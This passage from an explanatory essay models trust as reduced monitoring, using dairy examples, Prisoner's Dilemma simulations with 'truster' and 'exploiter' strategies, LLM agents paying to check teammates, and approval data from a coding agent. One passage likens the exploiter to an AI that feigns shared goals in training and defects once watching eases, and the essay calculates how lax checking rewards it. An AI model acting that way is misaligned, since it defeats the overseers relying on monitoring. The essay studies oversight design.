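The experimenters knew the failure rate in the simulator and chose the weights, but an operator at work often knows neither. Suppose the heater's manufacturer tells the dairy that leaks occur once in 5,000 hours, when the true figure is once in 200. The operator follows the square-root formula and checks every 50 hours, when she should check every 10 hours at the true rate. Her schedule costs the dairy 0.52 dollars an hour instead of 0.20. She overtrusts the heater judged by the true leak rate, but she checks exactly as often as she should given what she was told.

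Her colleague knows the true figure from the maintenance records, but he also checks every 50 hours because he would rather read the newspaper. His monitoring rate and degree of overtrust are the same as hers, but only he has made a bad decision. An engineer predicting how much steam the dairy will lose should compare both of them with the factual optimum, while a manager deciding whom to reprimand needs the optimum given what each of them knew. She needs correct figures and he needs a reason to care, but a monitoring record doesn't distinguish between the two operators.

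An operator can be excused for relying on bad information only until she has evidence against it. Suppose the manufacturer's figure implies that she will find a leak at about one check in 100, but she finds one at each of her first two checks. If the figure were right, that would happen about once in 10,000 times. If she still waits 50 hours before the third check, her decision is bad as well as her information.

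A clean record is much weaker evidence than it seems. Even if leaks occur every 200 hours on average, there is a 37 per cent chance of going 200 hours without one. If she doesn't check, she also can't tell whether there was no leak or she missed one. Early checks are therefore more useful than the formula implies, because they also help her decide how often to check later.

Gemma Innes-Jones proposed a similar distinction in a 2012 conference paper. According to Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, she recommended replacing the label "complacency" with "risk perception" and "risk tolerance". In these terms, the dairy operator failed to perceive the risk, while her colleague perceived it correctly and tolerated it.

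A British near miss in 2015 is harder to classify. Railway workers near Doncaster had walked back along the line safely while trains were running, and after lunch they assumed they could do so again. The whole team agreed afterwards that complacency was a factor. They misjudged the risk because they inferred too much from one safe walk, not because anyone had misinformed them. If one such walk in 100 ended in a near miss, 99 teams out of 100 would have been reassured in the same way. Reasoning badly from adequate information is a fault in the decision, even when it looks like a failure to perceive risk.

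"Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification for incidents involving British track workers since 2005, applied in 75 per cent of cases. Aerossurance acknowledges that investigators may have used it as a "convenient label". A finding of complacency based only on the fact that something went wrong would be open to the same objection as judging overtrust by the outcome.

### Who bears the cost

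Competing work changes the optimal checking rate because it changes what a check costs. If the filling line jams and leaving it for one check costs 16 dollars instead of 1, the dairy operator's best interval between checks rises from 10 hours to 40. This partly meets Lee and See's concern that a behavioural definition confuses trust with workload. When the operator checks less often because she has more urgent things to do, the optimal rate falls too, so she doesn't count as overtrusting the heater.

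The dairy may still lose a lot of steam, but the fault then lies with whoever gave one person both jobs. Moray and Inagaki objected to the word "complacent" because it blames the operator when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance). Calculating an optimal checking rate does not remove this problem. An operator in a badly designed job can still be eutactic (checking at the optimal rate), and a manager who sees only that may conclude that nothing needs to change.

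The size of the loss also depends on whose losses are included. Suppose a leak costs the operator 1 dollar an hour in lost bonus and the dairy 4 dollars an hour in steam. If it also leaves some of the milk badly heated, the expected harm to customers might bring the total to 100 dollars an hour. If a check still costs 1 dollar, the best interval between checks is 20 hours for the operator, 10 for the dairy and 2 for everyone together. An operator who checks every 10 hours is then sceptical if judged by her own interests, because she checks more often than they justify. She is eutactic if judged by the dairy's interests and complacent if judged by everyone's combined.

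We cannot choose among these three by calculation. Safety regulators will usually want to include the customers' interests, and they can bring the dairy's interests closer to the public's by fining it for badly heated milk. The operator will still have little reason to check more often unless the dairy changes her bonus or gives her the time.

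## When does reduced monitoring pay in repeated interactions?

The dairy could calculate how often to check its heater because a leak is equally likely whether or not anyone looks for it. But a partner with his own interests, such as a farmer who supplies the dairy's milk, may water the milk down only once he thinks nobody tests his deliveries any more. The failure rate then depends on the monitoring rate, so the dairy has to consider how the farmer will respond to its checks.

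### Meeting the same partner again

Suppose the farmer can deliver pure or watered milk, and the dairy can pay in full or find an excuse to pay less. A side that is honest loses 1 point, and the other side gains 2. If both are honest, each gets 1 point from the delivery, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one is honest, that side loses 1 point and the cheat gains 2. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma, with honesty as cooperation and cheating as defection.

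In a repeated game, the same two players meet for many rounds, and neither knows which round will be the last. Each can respond to what the other did before, which gives both a reason to cooperate. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised.

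To copy the partner, the player has to know what the partner did. Most models assume that finding this out takes no effort, but the dairy has to test the milk to find out whether it contains added water. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, therefore deduct points from a player for every round in which she checks. The deduction covers the effort of checking, remembering and deciding. By default it is 0.25 points, a quarter of what each player gains from a round of mutual cooperation.

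### Checking less after a good start

Han and colleagues then introduce a strategy that treats trust as reduced monitoring. A player who uses it, here called a truster, follows four steps:

1. She starts with tit-for-tat and checks her partner every round.
2. She subtracts the number of his defections from the number of times he cooperated. When the result reaches a threshold, 3 by default, she begins to trust him.
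3. From then on she always cooperates, and checks each round only with probability *p*, which is 0.25 by default.
4. If a check reveals a defection, she returns to tit-for-tat and checks every round until the game ends.

With a reliable partner, a truster in a 50-round game makes 3 checks at the start and then checks a quarter of the other 47 rounds on average. Her average cost per round is

0.25 × (3 + 0.25 × 47) / 50 ≈ 0.074

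A player who uses tit-for-tat pays 0.25 per round for the same cooperation, so the truster saves about 70 per cent of the cost.

She also becomes vulnerable to a partner who behaves well only while she is checking. Han and colleagues include such a partner, here called an exploiter, who cooperates until the threshold and then always defects. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once they stop watching it closely.

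If *n* rounds remain when the exploiter starts to defect, the average number of rounds in which he takes advantage of the truster is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) / *p*

This count includes the round in which she catches him. With 47 rounds left, it is 4 rounds when *p* = 0.25 and about 21 when *p* = 0.04. The second figure would be 25 if the game never ended, but some games end before she checks.

The formulas that Perret and colleagues give for these strategies lead to the following totals over 50 rounds:

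| Player and partner | Player's points, *p* = 0.25 | Player's points, *p* = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Truster with truster | 46.3 | 48.8 |
| Truster with exploiter | −12.5 | −25.5 |
| Exploiter with truster | 10.3 | 44.9 |
| Exploiter with exploiter | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A truster who checks less often gains only 2.5 points with a good partner but loses 13 with an exploiter, so checking less is worthwhile only if fewer than about one partner in six is an exploiter. Less checking also increases what exploiters earn. An exploiter earns 10.3 points from a truster who checks a quarter of the time, far less than the 46.3 he would earn by being a truster himself. If trusters check only one round in 25, he earns almost as much as they do from each other.

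Much of the truster's loss at *p* = 0.25 comes after she has caught the exploiter. She loses 4 points while she trusts him. She then loses a total of almost 11 more by checking him in every one of the remaining 43 rounds, although he never cooperates again.

### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players work out the best strategy. It follows a population in which players tend to copy those who earn more. Han and colleagues model 100 players who can always cooperate, always defect, use tit-for-tat, or be trusters or exploiters. From time to time, one player compares their average payoff per round with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

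1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × difference in payoff))

Players are more likely to copy someone who earns more than they do. With reliable partners, a tit-for-tat player earns 0.75 points per round and a truster earns 0.93, which gives the tit-for-tat player only a 50.4 per cent probability of copying the truster. But small advantages add up over many comparisons. If one truster joins 99 tit-for-tat players, the chance that trusting eventually takes over the population is about 2.1 per cent. If one tit-for-tat player joins 99 trusters, the chance that tit-for-tat takes over is about 0.4 per cent. Each chance would be 1 per cent if the two strategies earned the same.

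Very occasionally a player tries a strategy at random, and that strategy can then take over the population. Han and colleagues measure a strategy's success by the share of time during which the whole population uses it. Their results show which rules do well under the model's assumptions, and they offer them as hypotheses about people for experiments to test. In a laboratory study, Goeschl and Jarke found that people who had to pay to check a partner did so mainly in the early rounds, which fits the truster's rule.

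### Costs, stakes and careless trusters

In 50-round games, trusters are the most common type when a check costs between 0 and about 0.3 points. Tit-for-tat also does well when checks are free, but it becomes much rarer as their cost rises. At high costs, most of the population always defects, although there is still more cooperation than in a model without trusters and exploiters.

An intermediate checking probability *p* works best. Trusters who check frequently lose nearly as much payoff to checking as tit-for-tat players do. If trusters check too rarely, tit-for-tat takes over when each check reduces a player's payoff slightly, exploiters when the reduction is moderate, and players who always defect when it is very large. When the reduction is slight and trusters check too rarely, there is even less cooperation than if nobody could use either trust-based strategy.

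The 50-round totals partly explain this. In a population of only trusters and exploiters with *p* = 0.25, exploiters must make up about 71 per cent of the population before they earn more than trusters. At *p* = 0.04, they need to make up only 12 per cent, which can easily happen by chance alone.

Players in the model cannot change *p* or the threshold. Han and colleagues obtained the same patterns with thresholds of 5 and 10, so the choice of 3 does not seem to matter much. Fixing *p* probably matters more. In a population made up only of trusters, anyone who checked less would earn more, so less frequent checking would tend to spread until exploiters could return. It is unclear whether *p* would then settle at a safe level or keep rising and falling, and Perret and colleagues suggest letting both *p* and the threshold evolve.

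The model also puts trusters at a disadvantage by assuming that exploiters know the threshold exactly and defect as soon as it is safe. A real supplier would have to guess when the dairy had stopped testing every delivery, and if he cheated too early, the dairy would catch him at once.

Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff except the cost of a check. At a tenth of the normal stakes, mutual cooperation earns 0.1 points per round. In a 20-round game, a truster's checks cost about 0.09 points per round, so she gains almost nothing and defection prevails. Trusters do best at medium stakes. At 1,000 times the normal stakes, they nearly disappear from 20-round games and exploiters dominate. In longer games, trusters remain the most common type even at high stakes.

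Han and colleagues attribute the exploiters' success to the huge gain from a single defection. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward for cooperating grows by the same factor. Higher stakes also make players in the model copy higher earners more reliably, because the copying formula depends on the absolute difference in payoff. At normal stakes, a player copies someone who earns an extra 0.1 points per round just over half the time, but at 1,000 times the stakes they almost always do.

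Exact imitation makes it hard for cooperation to recover from exploiters in short games. When checks cost almost nothing relative to the stakes, tit-for-tat players in a population of exploiters earn more than the exploiters only if there are at least eight of them in a 20-round game, or three in a 100-round game. A smaller group quickly dies out unless players sometimes copy the wrong person. The result is therefore weak evidence that people should not trust a partner when a great deal is at stake, because it may partly reflect how the model represents learning.

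### Easier dilemmas and honest mistakes

Perret and colleagues extended the analysis to two games in which defecting is less tempting. In the Snowdrift game, two neighbours need to clear a shared road. Each would rather the other did the work, but would clear it alone rather than stay snowed in. In the Stag Hunt, two firms would both gain by adopting a new technical standard, but a firm that adopts it alone loses money. Neither firm has a reason to defect if it is sure the other will cooperate, so the problem is coordination.

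Perret and colleagues compared populations that could include trusters and exploiters with populations limited to tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. They also let players make mistakes, so that someone who meant to cooperate sometimes defected, or the reverse.

| Game | Effect of trust on cooperation, without mistakes | Effect with mistakes | Effect of lowering *p* from 0.25 to 0.04 |
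|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Raises it at every checking cost studied | Raises it most when 2–3 per cent of actions are mistakes | Less cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Limited | At least as good as without mistakes, up to a 10 per cent error rate | More cooperation |
| Stag Hunt | Little or none | Raises it | More cooperation |

Trusters are common in all three games, including the Stag Hunt, where they add little to cooperation when nobody makes mistakes. In that game, tit-for-tat helps cooperation get started, but once everyone cooperates, nobody gains by defecting. Players who always cooperate can then replace those who check, since checking lowers a player's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defectors can exploit players who always cooperate, so cooperation depends on players who still check sometimes.

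*Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction*, a July 2026 conference paper by Perret, Han and colleagues, also reports that trust promotes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when checks are costly, and in the Stag Hunt when players can make errors.

Mistakes change the result because tit-for-tat retaliates against them. Suppose the farmer waters one delivery by accident. The dairy underpays for the next one, he waters the one after, and the two keep taking turns punishing each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this feud lowers each side's average from 1 point per round to 0.5, before the cost of checks. If the dairy had missed the watered delivery, it would have lost 2 points once, and the feud would never have started. Each side loses 2 points on average after four rounds of feuding.

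Trusters miss most mistakes because they check only some rounds. If the farmer makes a mistake in 2 per cent of deliveries, the chance of at least one mistake in 47 rounds is about 61 per cent. A truster who checks each round with probability *p* = 0.25 has only a 21 per cent chance of catching one, and with *p* = 0.04 the chance is about 4 per cent. Mistakes still harm trusters. As the error rate rises, trusters become rarer and players who always defect become more common, but trusters remain fairly common at 5 per cent.

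A truster who checks less often unintentionally overlooks some defections, and she is as likely to miss a deliberate one as an accidental one. Overlooking defections therefore helps only if enough of them are accidental. This probably explains why less frequent checks reduce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where deliberate defection is tempting, but increase it in the other two games.

A truster who catches a mistake never trusts that partner again. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that real relationships can recover, and that allowing recovery could increase cooperation in the long run. It could also help exploiters, but Perret and colleagues think these exploiters might fail because they would have to cooperate for a long time before defecting again.

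That deterrent looks weaker if we compare the exploiter with an honest partner, who also cooperates throughout that period. Suppose the exploiter defects for an average of four rounds at *p* = 0.25, which gains him 4 points more than honesty would. After she catches him, he loses 1 point relative to honesty in a round when both defect, and 2 more when he returns to cooperation a round before she does. He is still 1 point ahead, before subtracting points for any checks he makes himself. If she waited longer before trusting him again, this would happen less often, but he would still gain each time. If she checked half the rounds, he would lose overall, because he could defect for only two rounds on average.

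### Users, developers and the decision to stop looking

In the models so far, both players have the same options. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) instead model users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system, and developers, who decide whether to make it safe. Some users always adopt and some never do. Tit-for-tat users adopt at first, check every round, and afterwards adopt only if the system was safe in the previous round. Trusting users begin in the same way, but after three safe rounds in a row they always adopt and check only a quarter of the time.

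Bashir and colleagues add a distrusting strategy that mirrors the trusting one. After three unsafe rounds in a row, a distrusting user stops adopting the system and checks only a quarter of the time to see whether it has become safe. If she finds that it has, she resumes regular checks. This spares her the checks that a trusting user makes every round on a developer known to be unsafe. In a ten-round game with an unsafe developer, a distrusting user makes 4.75 checks on average and a trusting user makes 10. With a safe developer, the numbers are reversed. A low monitoring rate can therefore accompany either use or rejection of the system, as with the radiologists Beth and Dina.

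In the main numerical examples, a user gains 4 points per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 points per round from each user who adopts. Safety costs the developer 0.5 points per round, and an unsafe developer pays a penalty for each round in which someone uses the system. The penalty is best read as an average, so a fine of 10 points that regulators impose in one unsafe round out of 20 counts as 0.5.

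In a very large population, Bashir and colleagues find three simple long-run outcomes that can be stable, meaning that a few people who try something else will do worse:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers provide unsafe systems and nobody adopts them | Unsafe systems harm users |
| Developers provide unsafe systems and everybody adopts them | Unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
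| Developers provide safe systems and everybody adopts them | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

These conditions do not include the cost of checking, and no user checks in any of the three outcomes. Bashir and colleagues nevertheless say that the safe outcome requires a low checking cost as well as a sufficient penalty. A sufficient penalty keeps developers building safe systems once everyone adopts without checking. If unsafe systems harm users, however, the outcome with no adoption is also stable, whatever the penalty. A low checking cost makes the population more likely to reach the safe outcome instead.

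Checks can also make up for a weak penalty, at least for a while. With a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 points per round and a safe one 3.5 if all users always adopt. But a user who checks leaves an unsafe developer after the first of ten rounds, so the developer averages only 0.39 points per round from her. If the other users always adopt, developers earn more by being safe once about 11 per cent of users check.

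The other 89 per cent get safe systems without checking, so users have a reason to leave checking to others. When too few users check, developers again do better by building unsafe systems. With this penalty and a checking cost of 0.5, Bashir and colleagues found cycles in which developers alternated between safe and unsafe systems, and users between unconditional adoption and more careful strategies. When the checking cost was very low, developers settled on safe systems and the distrusting strategy became the most common. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, then developers stopped providing safe systems, and finally adoption collapsed.

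Safe development survived higher checking costs when players learned by trial and error instead of copying one another. The simulations had 100 users and 100 developers, who mostly chose whatever had worked best for them but tried a random strategy 1 per cent of the time. With the penalty still at 0.1, enough users kept the trusting strategy at a checking cost of 1 to deter most unsafe development. At a cost of 2, safe development collapsed, but 56 per cent of developers still provided safe systems when players experimented 10 per cent of the time. At that higher rate, random choices alone kept about 6 per cent of users on a strategy that involves checking, roughly half of the 11 per cent needed to deter unsafe development. When players reacted more strongly to recent results, users gave up checking sooner and unsafe development returned at lower checking costs.

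Unlike in the earlier models, users in this one can regain lost trust, but they never need to because each developer is either safe or unsafe for the whole game. No developer earns a user's trust and then betrays it, and none improves after a user has given up on it. We therefore can't infer much from the three outcomes about a company that behaves well until its customers stop monitoring it.

Suppose, using the same numbers, that such a company provides a safe system for three rounds and an unsafe one for the other seven, with a penalty of 0.1. By a rough estimate, it would earn about 24 points from a trusting user who checks a quarter of the time, compared with 35 for staying safe. If she checked only one round in 25, the company would earn almost 35 points either way. If she never checked, it would earn about 38 with the seven unsafe rounds.

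## How is monitoring measured, and when does a low rate not show trust?

When studying real people and AI agents, a researcher first has to decide which observable act counts as a check, and then work out whether a low count has anything to do with trust. In a model of a repeated game, by contrast, every check is a separate event that reduces the player's payoff by a known amount.

### Five things to count

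| Measure | What the researcher counts | What the count misses | Cost to the person checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid check in a game | Each purchase of information about the partner | Anything the player can work out for free | A fixed price, which the experimenter sets |
| Request for raw data | Each time someone opens the readings behind a summary | Whether they understand the readings | Seconds or minutes, and more for a novice |
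| Gaze | How often and how long someone's eyes rest on a display | Whether they take anything in, and what they hear | A moment away from another task |
| Intervention | Each time someone stops or corrects the system | Every check that found nothing wrong | Lost work and the effort of stepping in |
| Approval log | Each request that someone accepts or refuses | Whether they read the request | A click, or the time it takes to read |

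Fewer interventions can be mistaken for less monitoring. Suppose the dairy operator reads the thermometer 40 times in a week, finds the milk too cool twice and steps in both times. After a repair, she still reads it 40 times a week but never has to step in.

An approval log can have the opposite fault. When software asks for permission before each step, every step leaves a record that looks like a check, even if the user clicked without reading.

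Paid checks in a game avoid most of these problems. A player who buys information presumably wants it, and every player faces the same price. But the game leaves out the other work that competes for an operator's attention in a real plant.

### Paying to inspect a partner

In Goeschl and Jarke's *Trust, but verify?* (2014), 152 students played a trust game in fixed pairs for 12 rounds. In each round the investor could keep 15 tokens or invest. If she invested, her partner could share, which gave her 30 tokens and him 25, or cheat, which gave her 5 and him 50. If she thinks he will share with probability *q*, she expects to earn 30*q* + 5(1 − *q*) tokens by investing, which is more than 15 when *q* is above 0.4.

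In one version of the game, investors saw after every round what their partner had done. In the other two, they learned nothing, not even their own earnings, unless they chose to check. Checking was free in one of these versions and cost 5 tokens in the other, a third of what an investor gained when her partner shared. Partners never found out whether anyone had checked them.

Investors invested about equally often in all three versions: 64 per cent of the time when they saw everything, 69 per cent when checks were free and 71 per cent when checks cost tokens. But they checked all 233 of their investments when checks were free, and 119 of 254 (47 per cent) when checks cost tokens.

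Before each round, investors also estimated how likely their partner was to share, and their average estimates did not differ significantly between the versions. A price of 5 tokens therefore halved the monitoring rate even though both groups expected about the same of their partners. If trust is an expectation, it would be wrong to conclude from the lower monitoring rate alone that the paying group trusted more.

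Within the paying group, checking does seem to follow trust. Investors checked mainly in the early rounds, and cut back only if they had found that the partner shared. Investing without a check also correlated more strongly with stated confidence in the partner (rank correlation 0.38) than investing with a check did (0.15). However, people who were less averse to risk and betrayal also invested unchecked more often, so part of the difference between individuals was temperament.

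Some of this confidence was misplaced. When checks cost tokens, investors' share of the pair's earnings fell from 47 per cent in the first six rounds to 39 per cent in the last six, because some partners began to cheat once they thought nobody was checking.

The published article *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2017) reports five conditions, with a low and a high price for checks and one condition in which nobody could check. In that condition the monitoring rate was zero by design, so only the decision to invest could show trust. The pairs still realised almost half of the gains available from investing.

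Ma, Sanfey and Ma (2020), in *The social cost of gathering information for trust decisions*, studied the checks people make before deciding whether to trust someone. On each of 240 trials, each of the 37 participants received 6 euros to keep or invest with a new partner. An investment grew to 24 euros, of which the partner returned either half or nothing. Before deciding, a participant could turn over up to 25 tiles, each showing whether the partner had returned money to an earlier investor (green) or not (red).

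Turning a tile cost 5 cents on half of the trials and was free on the other half. The researchers also told participants that on some trials the partner would learn how many tiles they had turned, but a computer generated all the partners.

Participants turned fewer tiles to check on their partner when tiles cost money. They also turned fewer free tiles when they thought the partner would find out. The most common belief was that a partner who saw them check a lot would be less likely to return the money. Neither the price of tiles nor the partner's knowledge of the checking significantly affected how often participants invested. A low rate of open checking may therefore come from tact, so researchers who want to measure trust should let people check in private.

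The study also shows why the number of checks cannot tell trust from distrust. The model that fitted best assumes that a person goes on checking until her uncertainty about the partner falls below a level she can tolerate. Suppose she starts with no opinion and has seen *g* green and *r* red tiles. With *a* = *g* + 1 and *b* = *r* + 1, the standard deviation of her belief about how often the partner returns money is

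√(*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)))

If she tolerates an uncertainty of 0.15, she stops after four tiles of the same colour, but needs nine if the colours alternate. She invests if the four tiles are green and keeps her money if they are red, but she makes four checks either way. Participants did turn fewer tiles for partners with a consistent record, good or bad.

### AI agents that pay a coin to check

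Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, applied a similar measure to language models. Four agents, A to D, each hold one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escapes when one of them submits the correct four-part password. The agents cannot see each other's answers, only who has endorsed an answer to which puzzle. In each round an agent has three options:

- It can pass.
- It can pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it for itself.
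- It can submit a password. If the password is right, all surviving agents escape, and if it is wrong, the agent that submitted it dies.

If nobody submits a password in a round, one agent dies at random. Each agent starts with four coins and keeps any it has left if it escapes. A, B and C are copies of the model under test, while D follows a script that determines when its answer is right. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, but they can infer it if two agents endorse different answers to D's puzzle or if a password fails.

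Models differ greatly in how much they check strangers, so Chen compared each model with a baseline version that had no memory of earlier games. The table gives the average number of checks per game for the baseline and for two conditions with memory.

| Model | No memory | D always right | Reduction | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 58% | 2.19 |
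| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 8% | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60 to 85 per cent, and the 95 per cent intervals for all four exclude zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because Chen marks its reduction as significant in the main results but reports in the appendix that the interval includes zero.

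A failure in the first game made some models aim more of their checks at D. GPT-5.1 directed 7 per cent of its checks at D's puzzle without memory and 48 per cent after the failure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. After one failure, Opus and Sonnet spread their checks over the whole team, including agents that had made no mistake.

When D was always right, GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer checks per game than it did without memory, and nearly all of the drop was in checks on A, B and C. Multiplying its checks per game by the share aimed at D gives about 0.20 checks on D per game without memory and 0.06 when D was always right. The drop may well reflect trust in the team, but the experiment did not vary the records of A, B and C.

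Sonnet's total barely depends on D's record. It made 2.20 checks per game when D was always right, 2.19 after one early failure, 2.13 after two and 2.15 after three. D answered correctly in all the later games, so Sonnet may have recovered its trust. Sonnet may also check less because memory of earlier games teaches it how the game usually goes. To separate these explanations, researchers could let a model keep its memory and replace D with a stranger after several games. If Sonnet still made about two checks per game, its reduction in checking would depend little on D. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much clearer case, since one early failure returned its checking to baseline.

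Checks per game are also hard to compare because some games last longer than others. Without memory, no model checked D's puzzle in the first round, and most such checks came in the second and third. A team that escapes in the first round therefore makes fewer checks partly because it has less time. Submitting a password early is itself a sign of trust, but counting checks per opportunity would separate it from choosing not to check.

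### Failures close together and far apart

Chen also varied when D failed. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its later checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24 per cent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. Both models made almost the same total number of checks under the two schedules, so the timing of the failures changed whom they checked rather than how often they checked.

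The paper concludes that clustered failures sustain suspicion for longer, but one of its own results fits this badly. When D failed in games 4 and 5, after three good games, Opus aimed only 27 per cent of its checks at D, less than when the failures were far apart. This average is lowered by the three games before D had failed. But even in games 9 to 11 the share was 39 per cent, well below the 55 per cent that Opus reached at the same stage when the failures came in games 1 and 2. A good start may have protected D's reputation with Opus, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious of a partner that failed after a good start than of one that failed at the start.

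According to Chen, an agent that merely counted evidence would not react more strongly to clustered failures, since both schedules have the same number of failures and the spread one includes a more recent failure. A stronger reaction to clustered failures therefore rules out simple counting, but it could still come from an agent that expects faults to last for a while, as they do when a pump wears out, and so treats two failures in a row as better evidence of a lasting fault than two isolated ones.

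### What checking less was worth

GPT-5.1 ended with the most coins under every schedule, including 3.80 per agent per game when D was always right. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the fewest, and 99 per cent of its agents' deaths under the schedules with failures came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. Chen takes this as a warning against rules that force AI agents to check each other as much as possible.

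The warning is reasonable where delay is harmful, but the game was bound to favour agents that check little, because each check costs a coin and someone dies in each round of hesitation. It also rewards a low rate of checking, whether or not the agent has reduced it. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by much less than Opus or Sonnet, but it had never checked much, so with a reliable D it kept more coins (3.44) than either of them (3.39 and 3.08).

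The study is a preprint about one game with easy arithmetic and a scripted partner. Each model played only five runs with the reliable D and ten with each schedule of failures. Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive and limits the claims to these six releases.

### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Outside the laboratory, some of the best records of how people check automation come from coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied millions of interactions with the company's models, including its coding agent Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it act without asking.

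New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Anthropic found that the share was over 40 per cent among users with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it about ten times.

Fewer approvals with more interruptions means at least a different kind of monitoring. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she has less need to interrupt. A user who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in. Whether she also monitors less depends on how much she watches, which neither figure reveals:

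interruption rate = share of turns watched × share of watched turns that she stops

A user who stops an agent on 9 per cent of its turns may be watching every turn or only half of them. If she watches only half, she must stop 18 per cent of the turns she sees, which is possible if she gives the agent harder tasks or has learned to recognise its mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know whether she had the agent's work on her screen and read it.

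The rise in automatic approval has possible causes other than trust. Anthropic notes that some users may have changed the default settings to match their preferences as they got to know the product. People who dislike the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. The company suspects that many people accept permission requests by reflex.

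The 97 per cent alone can't show that. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, someone who reads every one with perfect judgement will accept 97 per cent of them, and so will someone who reads nothing and refuses three at random. The plans are a useful comparison because they suggest that people look harder at decisions that shape the rest of the work. But a user who finds nothing wrong with a plan may still reject it because she prefers another design.

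A planted fault is much better evidence. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, because the command was dangerous whatever the agent had done before.

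However, the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, and they knew that someone was evaluating them. They may have been more careless than people at their own jobs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to hand this review to an automated classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

On 14 August 2026, the classifier became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans. A researcher who compares human approvals before and after that date will find a steep drop, even if no user's opinion of the agent has changed.

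### Telling trust from its rivals

The earlier rule for checking translated letters helps to sort out the rival explanations if we add one more quantity, *s*, the share of the loss that the user can still prevent. A check is then worth making when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *L* > *c*

Of these quantities, only *p*, the chance of an error, concerns the partner's reliability. A user may check rarely because she thinks *p* is low, which we would call trust. But she may also check rarely because she is too busy (*c* is high), cannot recognise an error (*d* is low), has no power to correct one (*s* is low), or is indifferent because somebody else bears the loss (*L* is low for her).

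Suppose a check normally costs 1 dollar and finds 90 per cent of errors, and an error costs 100 dollars. The user expects her usual program to get 2 per cent of letters wrong, or 0.5 per cent if it has an excellent record, and an unfamiliar program to get 5 per cent wrong. The table compares what a check saves with what it costs, in dollars per letter.

| Her situation | Usual program | Unfamiliar program |
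|---|---|---|
| The program has an excellent record | Saves 0.45, costs 1: no check | Saves 4.50, costs 1: check |
| She is busy, so a check costs 5 | Saves 1.80, costs 5: no check | Saves 4.50, costs 5: no check |
| She can prevent only a tenth of the loss | Saves 0.18, costs 1: no check | Saves 0.45, costs 1: no check |
| She bears only a tenth of the loss | Saves 0.18, costs 1: no check | Saves 0.45, costs 1: no check |

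She leaves her usual program unchecked in all four situations, but she would check an unfamiliar one only in the first. A baseline rate of how often she checks an unfamiliar program therefore separates trust from the other explanations, provided that the researcher measures it under the same conditions, including how busy she is.

The same control works for fatigue. If an operator has stopped checking her usual controller by the end of a shift, the researcher can give her an unfamiliar one then. She will check the new controller if she stopped because she trusted the old one, but if she is tired she will probably neglect both. Similarly, Dekarske and colleagues say that overrides may signal reduced trust when people have the right workload to supervise.

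Varying the partner's record is a limited test of whether a user stopped checking because of trust. Suppose the usual program starts to get 10 per cent of letters wrong. A check then saves 9 dollars, so the busy user, for whom it costs 5, will also begin to check. Her response shows that she keeps track of the record, but not that trust was why she had stopped checking. The test is better at ruling out complete indifference or powerlessness, because a user who loses nothing from an error, or can do nothing about it, has no reason to respond to any record.

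The researcher can test the other causes of a low checking rate by changing one at a time. She can give a stop button to an operator who couldn't stop the filling line, or pay a bonus for good milk to one who had no stake in it. If the operator then checks more often, trust alone did not explain the earlier low rate. Without a stake, there may be no trust to measure, since *Measurement of Trust in Automation* holds that trust becomes relevant only where there is uncertainty about performance and some risk.

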